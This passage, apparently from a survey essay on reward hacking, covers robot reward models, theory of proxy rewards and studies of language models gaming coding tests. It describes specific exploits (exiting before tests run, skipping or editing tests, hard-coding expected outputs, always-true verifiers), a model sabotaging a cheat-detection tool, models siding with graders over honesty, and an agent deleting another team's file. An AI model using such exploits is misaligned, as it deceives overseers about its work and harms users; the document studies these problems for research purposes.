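One remedy is to use a judge that can detect the mistake. Luo and colleagues trained a small success classifier for the drawer task on 384 labelled attempts, many of them by policies already trained on other rewards. Its training data, like that of VICE, therefore included the sort of failures that optimisation produces. Using the classifier as the reward for the second starting policy raised success by 15.8 points without increasing wrong-object failures. However, the classifier required labelled data and works for only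 one task.

Luo and colleagues' other remedy needs no labels. A wrong-object failure gets a high score because something in the images has moved in the right way. After each simulated attempt, they restored the scene's saved state, returned every object not named in the instruction to its starting position, and rendered the eight frames again. Robometer then scored the new frames. If the robot had opened the upper drawer, the new frames showed that drawer in its original position and the middle drawer still closed.

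This lowered the average score of wrong-object failures on the drawer task from 0.61 to 0.19, below the average for all attempts, while successes scored nearly the same as before. Training on the re-rendered reward raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by 1.9, about the same as with the completion signal. In the stacking arrangement where they had risen to 69 per cent, wrong stacks fell to zero, and success rose from 19 to 82 per cent. On the real arm, policies trained this way opened the wrong drawer in 10.8 per cent of trials.

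As a control, Luo and colleagues rendered the frames a second time without moving anything back. This did not help, so the improvement came from resetting the objects. In a second control, they gave no reward whenever an unnamed object had moved more than a millimetre. On the drawer task, this cut successes from 88 to 25 out of 512, because 85 of the starting policy's 88 successes had moved another drawer that far.

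The repair depends on a simulator that can restore and rearrange a scene, so it cannot be applied directly to video from a real robot. It also needs a list of the objects the instruction names, which is easy to make for "open the middle drawer" but harder for "tidy the table". It corrects only one kind of error and can hide others. If the robot knocks over a glass on its way to the drawer, the new frames show the glass upright again.

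Even a designer with access to the simulator's state might use a vision model, though the completion signal worked equally well, because nobody then has to write a test of success for each task. That test is one measurement for a drawer, but it would be much harder to write for folding a shirt.

### Cheap verdicts and credible ones

Wan and colleagues surveyed about 150 methods for judging robots and compared them on two properties. *Availability* is how few resources a verdict takes, how early in an attempt it arrives and how often the robot can get one. *Credibility* is how much we can infer about the task from a high score. The methods rely on people, written rules, trained models or signals from the robot's own policy, such as its uncertainty. They conclude that credibility falls as availability rises across these four groups.

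HIL-SERL keeps an operator beside the robot to take over when it goes wrong. This is expensive, but robots trained this way reached nearly perfect success on precise tasks within a few hours. By contrast, a policy's uncertainty takes almost no effort to measure, but it describes the policy rather than the task, so a robot could be entirely confident while opening the wrong drawer.

The claim is harder to support for written rules. LIBERO and CALVIN, two sets of simulated robot tasks that the survey cites, use a program to check whether the final state meets the goal. This check is instant and repeatable, and it is as credible as the condition someone wrote. Luo and colleagues' completion signal was similar. It took less computation than Robometer's score and was more credible. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that rules are easy to apply once the necessary state information is available, so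 their trade-off applies mainly to physical robots, for which that information is hard to get.

The survey's formal methods also show that a check's credibility depends on the question being asked. One of them, PNCBF, proves that a robot will respect a safety condition on every possible path, which no human observer could confirm by watching. But the proof covers only that condition, so it would not show whether the robot had opened the right drawer, and it holds only if the model of the robot's movements is correct.

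Human verdicts are not always credible either, since the hovering robot hand misled people. Much of the work in the survey still tries to avoid the trade-off by collecting human judgements once and reusing them. In *reward sketching*, for example, a person watches a recording and draws a curve of how much progress the robot is making. A model trained on a small number of these curves can then score a far larger collection of recordings. Wan and colleagues warn that how well the model replaces human judgement depends on how much the new attempts differ from those in its training data.

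Reinforcement learning makes that distance hard to control, because the policy keeps changing what the judge has to assess. The stacking experiment also showed that a judge can be reliable in one scene and unreliable in another that looks almost identical. With the same instruction, Robometer trained the robot to stack the correct cube in one arrangement and the wrong cube when the two had swapped places. Scoring a few hundred of the starting policy's attempts predicted both results, which a single figure for Robometer's accuracy could not have done.

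## Language models rewarded for right answers and passing tests

Robometer had to estimate from eight camera frames whether a drawer was open, but in many tasks for language models, a short program can compare an answer with the known one or run code to see whether it works. Developers call training on such checks *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), and it has become a standard stage in building language models. Lambert (2026), in *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, estimates that large reinforcement learning runs now cover about a million environments and occupy more than 10,000 processors for weeks. He writes that, on balance, this stage takes more computing power than the original training on text.

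### From a verdict to a change in the model

A language model writes one *token* at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. In a typical set-up it makes several attempts at the same problem, and the checker gives each a 1 or a 0. A widely used algorithm called GRPO then compares each attempt with the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If 4 of 16 attempts are right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right attempt has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes every token in the right attempts more likely and every token in the wrong ones less likely. An attempt with the right answer may still contain a false statement or a lucky guess, and training reinforces that too.

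When all 16 attempts at a problem fail, they all get the same reward, so the model learns nothing from the problem. This is another case of the bootstrap problem, which models mostly avoid because they have already learned from a great deal of human text, much as the screw-fitting robots had learned from demonstrations.

The terms used for robots apply fairly well to language models. The text in the model's context, including any files it has opened and the output of commands it has run, corresponds to sensor readings. Its actions are the tokens it writes, some of which run commands. The observer is the checker, which usually reads only the final answer to a mathematics problem. Wang and colleagues argue that ignoring the steps encourages models to guess, fabricate reasoning or misuse tools.

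Language models are least like robots when they answer questions that have a written answer. Nolfi's robot stayed beside the cylinder because each turn changed what its sensors picked up. A model solving an equation works mostly from its own earlier words and gets no outside feedback if those words are wrong. Coding tasks do provide an environment, but the tests are often on the same computer as the work, just as the scale was within reach of the sorting robot's arm. A Khepera robot also began with random weights, whereas a language model has already been trained on text about software tests, examiners and cheating before it receives its first reward.

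### Passing the tests without writing the program

A *unit test* runs part of a program on a chosen input and compares the output with the expected one. In March 2025, OpenAI researchers described exploits that one of their reasoning models had found while being trained to change a codebase so that such tests passed.

In one exploit, the model wrote code that quit immediately, before all the tests had run, and returned an exit code of zero, which means that a program ended without errors. The checker counted this as a pass. In another, the model's code raised a signal that made the test software skip the tests. Both exploits worked on many unrelated problems, so the model could use them without learning anything about the task at hand. Other exploits were specific to particular tasks, such as copying expected values out of the test files or writing a verification function that always returned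 "true".

A designer can block the first exploit by requiring a separate result for each test. Copied values are harder to prevent, because a program that stores the right outputs does pass the tests.

In October 2025, Ziqian Zhong, Aditi Raghunathan and Nicholas Carlini published ImpossibleBench, which measures this behaviour. They altered the tests in existing coding tasks to contradict the written instructions. For instance, if the instructions ask for a function that adds two numbers, an altered test might require 2 + 2 to equal 5. A model can pass only by violating the instructions, so its pass rate measures how often it cheats.

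GPT-5, a leading model at the time, passed 76 per cent of the tasks in one version of the benchmark built from real software projects. Models edited the tests, wrote special cases for the test inputs, or redefined when two values count as equal. Hiding the tests reduced cheating almost to zero but also made honest work on ordinary tasks harder, because programmers use tests to find their mistakes. The benchmark evaluates models after training and gives them no reward, so its results cannot establish that reinforcement learning caused the cheating.

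Most real tasks can be solved, so an agent that passes the tests may not have cheated. In *EvilGenie*, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave coding agents solvable problems in an environment where they could easily hard-code the expected outputs or edit the test files. They looked for cheating with extra hidden tests, a check for edited files, and a language model that judged the agent's work. They then compared the results with human review. The language model was highly effective at detecting cheating in unambiguous cases, and the hidden tests added very little.

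That is surprising, because hidden tests are the obvious remedy. They work like the heavy blue parcels, which separated sorting by weight from sorting by colour. But an agent that didn't cheat can also fail a hidden test because its program has a bug, so a failure does not show cheating. Someone who reads the code, however, can see a list of memorised answers.

### What else a cheating model learns

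In November 2025, Anthropic researchers reported an experiment on the wider effects of rewarding such cheating. They gave a pretrained model information about some exploits, either in specially written training documents or in its instructions. They then trained it on coding environments from Anthropic's production training that they knew could be exploited. The exploits included quitting early, returning an object that counted as equal to anything, and adding a file that made the test software report every test as passed.

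The researchers dated the start of cheating to the point where it succeeded in more than 2 per cent of attempts. From about then, the model also behaved worse on all six of their evaluations of misaligned behaviour. In a comparison run on the same environments, a penalty discouraged cheating, and scores on those evaluations did not get worse. When the researchers asked the cheating model to work on a tool for detecting cheating, it deliberately weakened the tool in 12 per cent of attempts, although the training had not rewarded sabotage.

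The researchers then repeated the training with an instruction that cheating was acceptable in this setting. The model still cheated more than 99 per cent of the time, but the wider misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90 per cent. They explain that cheating goes together with other kinds of misconduct in the text models learn from, so training one strengthens the others, and permission weakens this association. A checker that counts passing tests would have given the two models almost the same score.

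The result depends on a model that has learned to cheat, which the researchers arranged by choosing exploitable environments and supplying the exploits. It therefore doesn't show how often ordinary training has the same outcome. Instructions that permit cheating may not be a complete remedy. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* cites 2026 work in which models trained with such instructions still generalised in undesirable ways.

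### Credit for some of the tests

A program that passes nine out of ten tests gets no credit under an all-or-nothing reward. Rewarding each test passed would give the model more guidance, and might reduce its incentive to cheat because an honest partial solution would get some reward.

*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) compared the two rewards on programming problems. A small model could cheat by redefining the function that ran the tests. Cheating began slightly later with pro-rata rewards, but the difference was not statistically significant. By the end of training, the model cheated about equally often under both rewards.

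Suppose full marks are worth 3 points and the model's honest programs pass six tests out of ten. They score 0 under the all-or-nothing rule and 1.8 under the pro-rata rule, while a program that disables the tests scores 3 under either. Partial credit reduces the advantage of cheating from 3 points to 1.2, which may delay cheating, but cheating still scores higher until the honest programs pass every test.

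Partial credit can still help a model learn. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) compares rewards for models that search for information and then answer a question. One reward required an exact match with the reference answer. Another used the F1 score, which is usually calculated from the words two answers share:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

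Precision is the share of the words in the model's answer that appear in the reference, and recall is the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer. If the reference is "Oskar Pfungst" and the model answers "Pfungst", precision is 1 and recall is ½. F1 is then about 0.67, while an exact-match rule would give 0.

The untrained model matched the reference answer exactly on 9.2 per cent of new questions. In the longest set of runs, training on F1 alone raised this to 35.2 per cent, the highest figure in that set, while the exact-match reward improved performance only late in training. In the other two sets, F1 combined with a reward for correct formatting gave the best results. F1 alone was less dependable, and in one run performance collapsed for about 60 steps. With three random seeds, this is modest evidence that partial credit gives a faster start. This kind of question-answering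 task has no test function that a model could disable, so the results are not evidence about cheating.

### Answering questions about a video without following it

A model can also get the right answer from the wrong part of the input. Given a video and a question, it may be able to guess the answer from the question's wording and a few familiar objects. Xu (2026), in *When Does a Video-Language Model Stop Watching?*, tracked how this guessing developed in an 8-billion-parameter model trained on video questions. The model received 0.9 points for a correct answer and 0.1 for using the required format.

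To test whether the model used the video, Xu shuffled the frames and asked the same multiple-choice question again. Xu took an unchanged answer as a sign that the model was not following the events. The test resembles Pfungst's trials with blinders, except that Pfungst hid the unwanted cue from Hans, while Xu disrupted the information the model was supposed to use. Because the frames remained visible, the test can detect only whether the model ignored their order.

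At first, the model gave the same answer after the shuffling in 75 to 78 per cent of cases. The figure rose abruptly between about the 16th and 24th training steps and settled at about 91 per cent. A second run with a different random seed produced almost the same curve. Since about three-quarters of the early model's answers did not change, either it was already neglecting the order of events or many of the questions did not depend on that order. Xu nevertheless describes the early model as genuinely sensitive to the shuffling.

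Xu then added a penalty of λ points for any answer that was correct and stayed the same after shuffling. The results on a separate set of questions, once training had levelled off, were:

| Penalty λ | Answer unchanged by shuffling | Correct | Correct and unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91% | 82% | 78% |
| 1 | 67% | 61% | 47% |
| 2 | 48% | 55% | 38% |

Xu interprets the drop in accuracy as the loss of an inflated part of the score, leaving answers that really depend on the video. The table partly supports this. The share of answers that were correct and changed after shuffling, which is the second-to-last column minus the last, rose from 4 per cent without the penalty to 14 and then 17 per cent.

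But the formula can also give a wrong answer more points than a correct one. With λ at 1, a correct answer that stays the same when the frames are shuffled earns 0.9 + 0.1 − 1 = 0 points, while a wrong answer in the right format earns 0.1. Some correct answers should stay the same, such as the answer to a question about the colour of a car. A model could also avoid the penalty by learning to detect shuffled frames and change its answer whenever it sees them, without getting any better at following events in ordinary videos. Xu's test would not reveal this, because it used the same kind of shuffling as the penalty.

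The penalty's effect also depended on when it began. Xu took the model at three stages of the unpenalised run and trained each copy for 50 more steps with λ at 1. When the penalty began before the abrupt rise, unchanged answers fell to 60 per cent. When it began during the rise, they fell to roughly 74 to 78 per cent, and when it began afterwards, they stayed at about 78 to 88 per cent. This suggests that designers should look for shortcuts early. As Xu acknowledges, the experiment involved only one model and one form of penalty, so other models may become harder to correct sooner, later or not at all.

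### Models that side with the grader

Each exploit described so far works on a particular kind of test. A model might also learn a more general policy of working out what its grader rewards and doing that. Researchers call this *reward-seeking*.

To tell a reward-seeking model from one that follows its developer's intentions, Axel Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos, style guides and news articles, as they describe in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. The documents for one copy described a grader that preferred one way of writing code and users who preferred another. The documents for the other copy reversed the two preferences. Then they gave both copies ordinary coding tasks and calculated

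gap = (rate of a habit when the grader prefers it and users do not) − (rate of the same habit when users prefer it and the grader does not)

A positive gap means the model's choices match the grader's preference. The researchers used trivial habits with no correct answer, such as choosing single or double quotation marks.

The researchers needed two opposed preferences because their first attempt, which described only one party's wishes at a time, did not work. A model that learned only that the grader liked double quotation marks might infer that users liked them too, and use them to please users. The researchers also kept the preferences out of the model's instructions, since a capable model might recognise the test and respond to that. As a check, they trained one model to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership, and the method identified the right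 party each time.

The most striking results came from a test of honesty in which the model could complete its task only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. The researchers used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved early and late in a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. One set of documents described a grader that rewarded completing the task and leaders who wanted honesty. In the other set, the grader rewarded honesty and the leaders wanted the task completed.

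| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's honesty depended more on the grader than the early version's did, and was not simply lower. When the documents described a grader that rewarded honesty, the late version broke its promise less often.

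On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, the tendency to side with the grader also rose during the run, while preferences between the other parties changed comparatively little. In a separate comparison, the open model gpt-oss-120b shifted towards the grader by an average of 33 percentage points, and a version that others had trained to cheat on tests shifted by 86 points.

Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested, most of which involved code. As a side effect, both sets of documents lowered the early version's rate of broken promises well below its starting level, probably because they drew attention to honesty in general. o3 may also not be typical. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (4 December 2026), vigji reported that the effect did not appear in an attempt to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers have published versions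 from before and after this kind of training. The two models and their training differ in too many ways to tell why.

One possible reason is that the training is varied. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The framework predicts that, with a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as reward-seeking.

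To illustrate, suppose a model can succeed in each environment either by a trick that works only there or by a general strategy that works everywhere. The general strategy starts out 1,000 times less likely than each trick, and each successful use of either makes it 1 per cent more likely relative to everything else. For simplicity, suppose also that the trick and the general strategy get equal practice whenever an environment comes up.

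After 1,000 rounds in a single environment, the trick and the general strategy have each grown about 21,000-fold, so the general strategy is still 1,000 times less likely. If the same 1,000 rounds are spread over ten environments, each environment's trick grows for only 100 rounds, or 2.7-fold. The general strategy still grows 21,000-fold over all 1,000 rounds, which makes it almost eight times as likely as any one environment's trick.

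*Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a more careful toy model. In that model, enough variety can make reward-seeking dominant by the end, however rare it is at the start. The variety needed follows a nearly straight line when plotted against the initial frequency of reward-seeking, with both on logarithmic scales.

The same reasoning favours any strategy that works everywhere, including reading the instructions carefully and following them. Variety alone does not favour reward-seeking over following instructions, but environments where the grader is wrong do, because the reward-seeker scores higher in them. The sorting robot needed more kinds of parcel to stop it relying on colour. But if the inspector is always right, a robot that sorts by weight and one that does whatever the inspector rewards will sort every parcel the same way, however many kinds there are.

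### What a low rate of cheating means

By late 2026 some leading models rarely cheated in independent tests. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched at the start of December by the AI safety company Gray Swan, reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs and GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1 per cent. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0 per cent and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6 per cent.

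The scenarios include more than software tests. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a storage area shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using. Anyone who checked only the free space would have recorded a success. Faisal also gives a rate of 62.8 per cent for Gemini 3.8 Flash, from Google's previous generation.

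If a developer's next model scores lower on the same scenarios, it cheats less in those situations, which matters to anyone who uses it for similar work. Gray Swan keeps the scenarios private so that developers cannot train on them, which makes a low score more informative. But the tracker is too new to show how the rates change over time, and the Google models differ in more than their release dates.

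An average can also hide where the cheating occurs. A model that cheated in a fifth of its runs on one scenario and never on the other 24 would score 0.8 per cent. Someone whose work resembled that one scenario would encounter cheating far more often than the average suggests.

The rate also doesn't show why a model refrains from cheating. The model may be doing what the user intends, or it may have learned that graders now penalise cheating, in which case its behaviour could change where it sees no sign of a grader. The late version of o3 broke 9 per cent of promises, which would have looked reassuring without the 87 per cent figure beside it.

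Other evaluators still find cheating widespread. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports it in all of the institute's capability evaluations. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, concludes that more capable models cheat in more sophisticated ways, and that models may cheat more severely when they are stuck. The rate of cheating can therefore fall while the remaining incidents become more serious, and counting runs does not measure severity.

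### Rewarding the steps

A right answer can follow from bad reasoning, so a designer might add a *process reward*, which is a reward for the quality of the intermediate steps. In 2022 Jonathan Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind compared this with rewarding only final answers, using school-level mathematics word problems. The two approaches produced similar numbers of wrong answers, and rewarding only final answers took less human labelling.

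The difference was in the reasoning. In the best earlier results, 14.0 per cent of solutions with correct answers contained a mistaken step. Uesato and colleagues reduced this to 3.4 per cent, and found that correct reasoning required feedback on the steps or a learned reward model that imitated such feedback. Checking only the answers would have revealed little of this improvement.

In January 2025, Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, proposed a method called MONA for tasks that take several steps. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an early step with the rewards that follow it, so it can teach a model to prepare an exploit that pays off later. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". It gives each step only its own immediate reward plus an overseer's judgement of how useful that step looks for the future:

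ordinary credit for step *t* = *r*ₜ + γ*r*ₜ₊₁ + γ²*r*ₜ₊₂ + …

MONA's credit for step *t* = *r*ₜ + *A*ₜ

Here *r*ₜ is the immediate reward, γ the discount factor and *A*ₜ the overseer's approval. The overseer thinks ahead, but the model receives no reward for what actually happens later. Unlike potential-based shaping, which leaves the best policy unchanged, MONA is meant to change it when the best policy under the original reward is an exploit.

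In one experiment, a model wrote tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. Suppose its programs pass thorough tests 60 per cent of the time and trivial tests every time. Ordinary training credits thorough tests with 0.6 and trivial ones with 1, so the model learns to write trivial tests. With MONA, the credit for tests comes from the overseer's rating of them. If the overseer rates thorough tests 0.9 and trivial ones 0.1, the model learns to write thorough tests. Farquhar and colleagues found that ordinary training led to weaker tests and that MONA prevented this.

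The same contrast appeared in a small grid world where an agent should push only one box into a hole. A camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in, but the agent could block the camera with one box and collect more reward. Ordinary training taught the agent to do this, but MONA did not, because moving a box in front of the camera earned no immediate reward and the overseer had no reason to approve it.

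MONA cannot prevent single-step exploits, such as writing a program that quits before its tests run, because the model still receives the reward immediately. The method also limits the model to steps whose value the overseer can recognise in advance. For example, an overseer judging AlphaGo's Move 37 when it was played might have rated it poorly.

Work from 2026 gives reasons both for and against rewarding more than the answer. Wang and colleagues worry about fabricated reasoning, which is a reason to look at the steps. Xu used a penalty to try to reward answers that depended on the order of the video. The penalty raised the share of answers that were correct and depended on that order, but it also showed that a badly chosen extra term can reward a mistake more than a right answer.

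The main argument against process rewards is that whoever or whatever judges the steps can also be wrong. People are too slow to read millions of attempts, so the judge is usually another language model. Wang and colleagues warn that a model trained by such a judge can learn to cater to the judge's biases and blind spots. The judge also has access only to what the model writes, so it will reward a convincing derivation even if the model reached the answer by a shortcut. A checker that compares final answers cannot detect the shortcut either, but a persuasive derivation will not make it accept a wrong answer.

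## What the cases share and where they differ

All seven learners below found a way to earn reward that nobody had planned. In every case except the small robot's, the designer had reason to object to it.

| Case | What earned reward | Observer | What the learner did | How it came to light | What changed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small robot and cylinder | Time near the cylinder | Scoring program | Rocked back and forth beside it without recognising it | Nolfi studied its movements and its network | Nothing, because it did the job |
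| Evolved oscillator | A large signal at the right frequency | Instruments, for 2 milliseconds | Some circuits amplified radio signals | An oscilloscope showed small, unsteady signals | No repair, but half the runs produced oscillators |
| Simulated bicycle | Riding towards the goal | Simulator | Rode in circles | The path it took | Later theory: subtract points for riding away |
| Simulated hand | Looking like a grasp on video | People | Hovered between camera and object | OpenAI does not report this | White lines that made depth visible |
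| Hide-and-seek | Seeing a hider, or staying unseen | Simulator | Seekers rode on boxes | Researchers watched the games | Hiders learned to lock the boxes |
| Robot arm and drawer | A high score from Robometer | Vision model | Opened the wrong drawer more often | The simulator recorded which drawer moved | Putting other objects back before scoring |
| Language models and code | Passing tests | Test software | Quit before the tests ran, or copied expected answers | People and other models read the code | Closed loopholes, hidden tests, penalties |

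In the bicycle case, as in the brick and boat cases, the reward measured the wrong thing. The simulator tracked the bicycle's progress accurately, but the reward was for that progress, and the designers wanted the bicycle to reach its destination.

In the hand and drawer cases, the observer was wrong about what had happened. The people judging the hand could not tell gripping from hovering because both looked the same in the picture. Robometer's eight frames showed which drawer had moved, but its score hardly depended on that. A second camera would have helped with the hand, but probably not with the drawer.

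In hide-and-seek, the fault was in the simulator, which let agents push themselves along without touching the ground. The seekers still found the hiders, so the result was right within the game and only the method was unforeseen, as with Nolfi's robot. Krakovna and colleagues argue that such problems come from a false assumption about the world, which designers can also make without a simulator. They imagine a system for routing real traffic whose designer never considered that the road network's software might have security holes.

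Two more cases each have two causes. Layzell's reward for amplitude favoured amplifiers of any kind, and his short sample made an unsteady radio signal look like a steady oscillation. In the other, a language model that quits before its tests run exploits a rule that rewards a clean exit, while one that redefines equality gives the checker false results.

Wang and colleagues sort reward hacking by what the learner exploits: surface features such as length, shortcuts in reasoning, the biases of a judge, or the surrounding tools and sensors. They group camera-angle tricks with rewritten tests because both interfere with how someone observes the work. Their scheme is useful for deciding what to guard, but it doesn't cover Nolfi's robot, which didn't exploit anything.

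### When one reward can safely stand in for another

In 2022 Skalse, Howe and colleagues, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when a designer can optimise a stand-in for the true reward with no risk of making things worse. Let *J*₁(π) be the total that policy π can expect under the true reward, and *J*₂(π) the total under the stand-in. The strict reversal that makes the two rewards hackable is then, for some pair of policies,

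*J*₁(π) < *J*₁(π′) and *J*₂(π) > *J*₂(π′)

For example, a cleaning robot can clean the whole house, clean every room but one, or do nothing. Its owner values these outcomes at 10, 6 and 0. The robot gets a reward of 1 for cleaning the whole house and 0 for anything else.

| Policy | Worth to the owner | Reward for success |
|---|---|---|
| Clean the whole house | 10 | 1 |
| Clean every room but one | 6 | 0 |
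| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Clean the whole house on 30% of days, otherwise do nothing | 3 | 0.3 |

Among the first three policies, the reward never reverses the owner's ranking, but it scores an almost clean house the same as an untouched one. Adding the fourth policy, which chooses at random each day, does produce a reversal, because this policy earns more reward than the robot that reliably cleans every room but one and is worth half as much to the owner.

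The designer could give partial credit, *b*, for the almost clean house. A robot that finishes the house on a share *p* of days then earns more reward than the almost-finisher if *p* is above *b*, and is worth more to the owner if *p* is above 0.6. The two rankings differ whenever *p* is between *b* and 0.6. They match for every *p* only if *b* = 0.6, which makes the reward equal to the owner's scale divided by ten.

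Skalse and colleagues studied environments with finitely many states and actions. They proved that two rewards are unhackable over all stochastic policies, which may choose actions at random, only if the rewards rank every policy identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. A reward that gives every policy the same value is safe, but a learner can't learn anything from it.

For policies that can change their behaviour over time, the proof resembles the calculation with *b*. It mixes the best policy and the worst by tossing a weighted coin at the start to choose between them. Any other policy is worth the same as some mix under the true reward, and the same as some mix under the stand-in. If those two mixes differ, a mix halfway between them ranks above the policy under one reward and below it under the other. Policies that must behave the same way whenever they are in the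 same state need a longer proof, because they would have to toss the coin at every step, which is not equivalent to tossing it once at the start.

The problem remains even if we consider only good policies, because the theorem also applies to the set of all policies within any fixed margin of the best. It applies to the set of nearly deterministic policies too. The theorem requires only a small region in which action probabilities can vary freely.

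Skalse and colleagues showed that for a finite list of policies, however, there is always an informative proxy reward that differs from the true reward but never ranks two policies in the opposite order. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a small oversight in this result, which fails if the policies differ only in how much they do of one thing instead of another.

Knowing that a safe stand-in reward exists does little to help find it. Skalse and colleagues describe a robot that either cleans or skips each of three rooms. If the owner values the attic, bedroom and kitchen equally, a reward for the attic and bedroom alone is safe, but a reward for only the attic is unsafe because it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen together. If the attic is worth 1, the bedroom 1.5 and the kitchen 2, counting clean rooms is safe. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead,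 counting rooms is unsafe because it ranks the attic and bedroom, worth 2.5 together, above the kitchen.

The finite result also doesn't cover many modern learners, such as language models, which usually pick each token at random according to the probabilities they calculate.

However, a hackable reward will not necessarily be hacked. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their condition may be too strict, because it counts a pair of policies even if training would never produce either one. For example, a dishwashing reward is hackable because it would give a low score to a robot that solved climate change but left the dishes, though such a robot is not a practical concern.

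In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) proposed a definition of reward hacking closer to how designers work. A designer usually has some ordinary behaviour in mind, such as normal driving, and picks a reward that tends to be higher when that behaviour gives good results. The definition therefore starts from a *base policy* under which the stand-in reward and the true reward are positively correlated. Reward hacking occurs if optimising the stand-in leaves the true reward lower than it was under the base policy.

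By this definition, whether the drawer robot hacked its reward depends on how much harm opening the wrong drawer does. Training on Robometer increased wrong-drawer openings slightly more than it increased successes. The robot therefore ended up slightly worse than it started if opening the wrong drawer does as much harm as opening the right one does good, but it improved if the harm is half as large.

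Laidlaw and colleagues also proved that penalizing departures from the base policy can guarantee an improvement in the true reward, and that a stronger correlation allows a smaller penalty. The usual penalty for language models compares the two policies' action probabilities. They recommend comparing how often each policy reaches each situation and takes each action there, because a small change in steering can put a car somewhere quite different. Their penalty worked better in every environment they tested.

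*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* extends the theory to the fault in hide-and-seek, where the reward is the same in the simulator and the real world but the consequences of actions differ. The paper proves that if some policies rank above others in the simulator, and the ranking differs from the real one, then at least one pair of policies is in reversed order. This again holds over any region of policies that can vary freely. Limiting the agent to a finite list of policies no longer guarantees that reversals can be avoided. The paper also derives a limit on how far ahead an agent can plan before the reversals exceed a chosen size, which is a reason to keep simulated attempts short.

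### Whether more capable learners exploit more

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested what happens with a flawed reward as the learner improves. They wrote nine flawed rewards for four simulated environments and trained neural networks on them, varying the number of parameters by factors of 100 to 10,000.

| Environment | Flawed rewards | True reward fell in larger networks | Fell abruptly |
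|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Covid restrictions | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Riverraid, an Atari game | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Insulin dosing | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In one traffic task, a network controlled a car joining a highway. The designers wanted short journeys, but the reward was the average speed of all the cars. Smaller networks merged the car into traffic, which slowed the other cars a little. Networks above a certain size stopped the car on the ramp, so the traffic on the highway never slowed down.

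An invented example shows why keeping one car stationary can score well when the reward is average speed. Suppose 20 cars travel at 25 metres per second, and letting another car in slows all 21 to 22 metres per second. If the extra car stands still instead, the average speed is (20 × 25 + 0) / 21, or about 23.8, which is higher than 22. One stationary car can't lower the average speed very far, because its speed can't go below zero, but its journey time has no upper limit. Over 5 kilometres, merging gives every car a journey of under four minutes, while making one car wait an hour raises the average journey time to more than six minutes.

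Abrupt changes are a particular problem for anyone who extrapolates from tests of a small model. A high correlation between the flawed reward and the true one also gave little protection. In most of the tasks Pan and colleagues examined, the two remained strongly correlated even in policies that exploited the difference between them.

The count of five failures depends on what the researchers chose as the true reward. In the Covid task, larger networks imposed restrictions earlier and kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. Pan and colleagues counted this as a failure because early restrictions may be politically unpopular. In the insulin task, larger networks reduced the patient's risk but used more insulin, which is a failure for a patient who wants the cheapest treatment. Someone else might prefer the larger networks in both cases. Training length also mattered.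 In Riverraid, where larger networks did no harm, longer training on a reward that barely penalised jerky flying eventually lowered the true reward.

Later studies of language models give mixed evidence on whether larger or more capable models exploit flawed tests more. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, trained models on programming tasks whose tests had known loopholes. The smallest model rarely used the loopholes, while one about nine times as large eventually used them in roughly two-thirds of its attempts. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, likewise found that more capable models generally cheated more on tests that contradicted their instructions, though newer Claude models cheated less than an older one.

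Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, found the opposite. Their models had to answer harmless questions about images and refuse risky ones. They call the reward outcome-only, but it scored the form of the response and strongly favoured refusing. The rate of hacking, as judged by a much larger model, fell from 42.6 per cent in a model with 2 billion parameters to 18.3 per cent in one with 32 billion. Even so, in 54.9 per cent of comparisons, the largest model's response was worse than the one it gave before reinforcement learning.

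*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks. Nearly all the agents passed almost all the tests they could see. Stronger models did better on hidden tests that combined the same features, so the gap between their scores on the visible and hidden tests was smaller.

These results may be compatible, because a more capable model is better both at the task and at finding loopholes. In Yao and colleagues' experiment, the loophole was refusing to answer, which any model can do, so greater ability mainly improved the honest alternative. The programming loopholes took some skill to find. In ImpossibleBench, no honest solution could pass, so being better at honest programming did not help.

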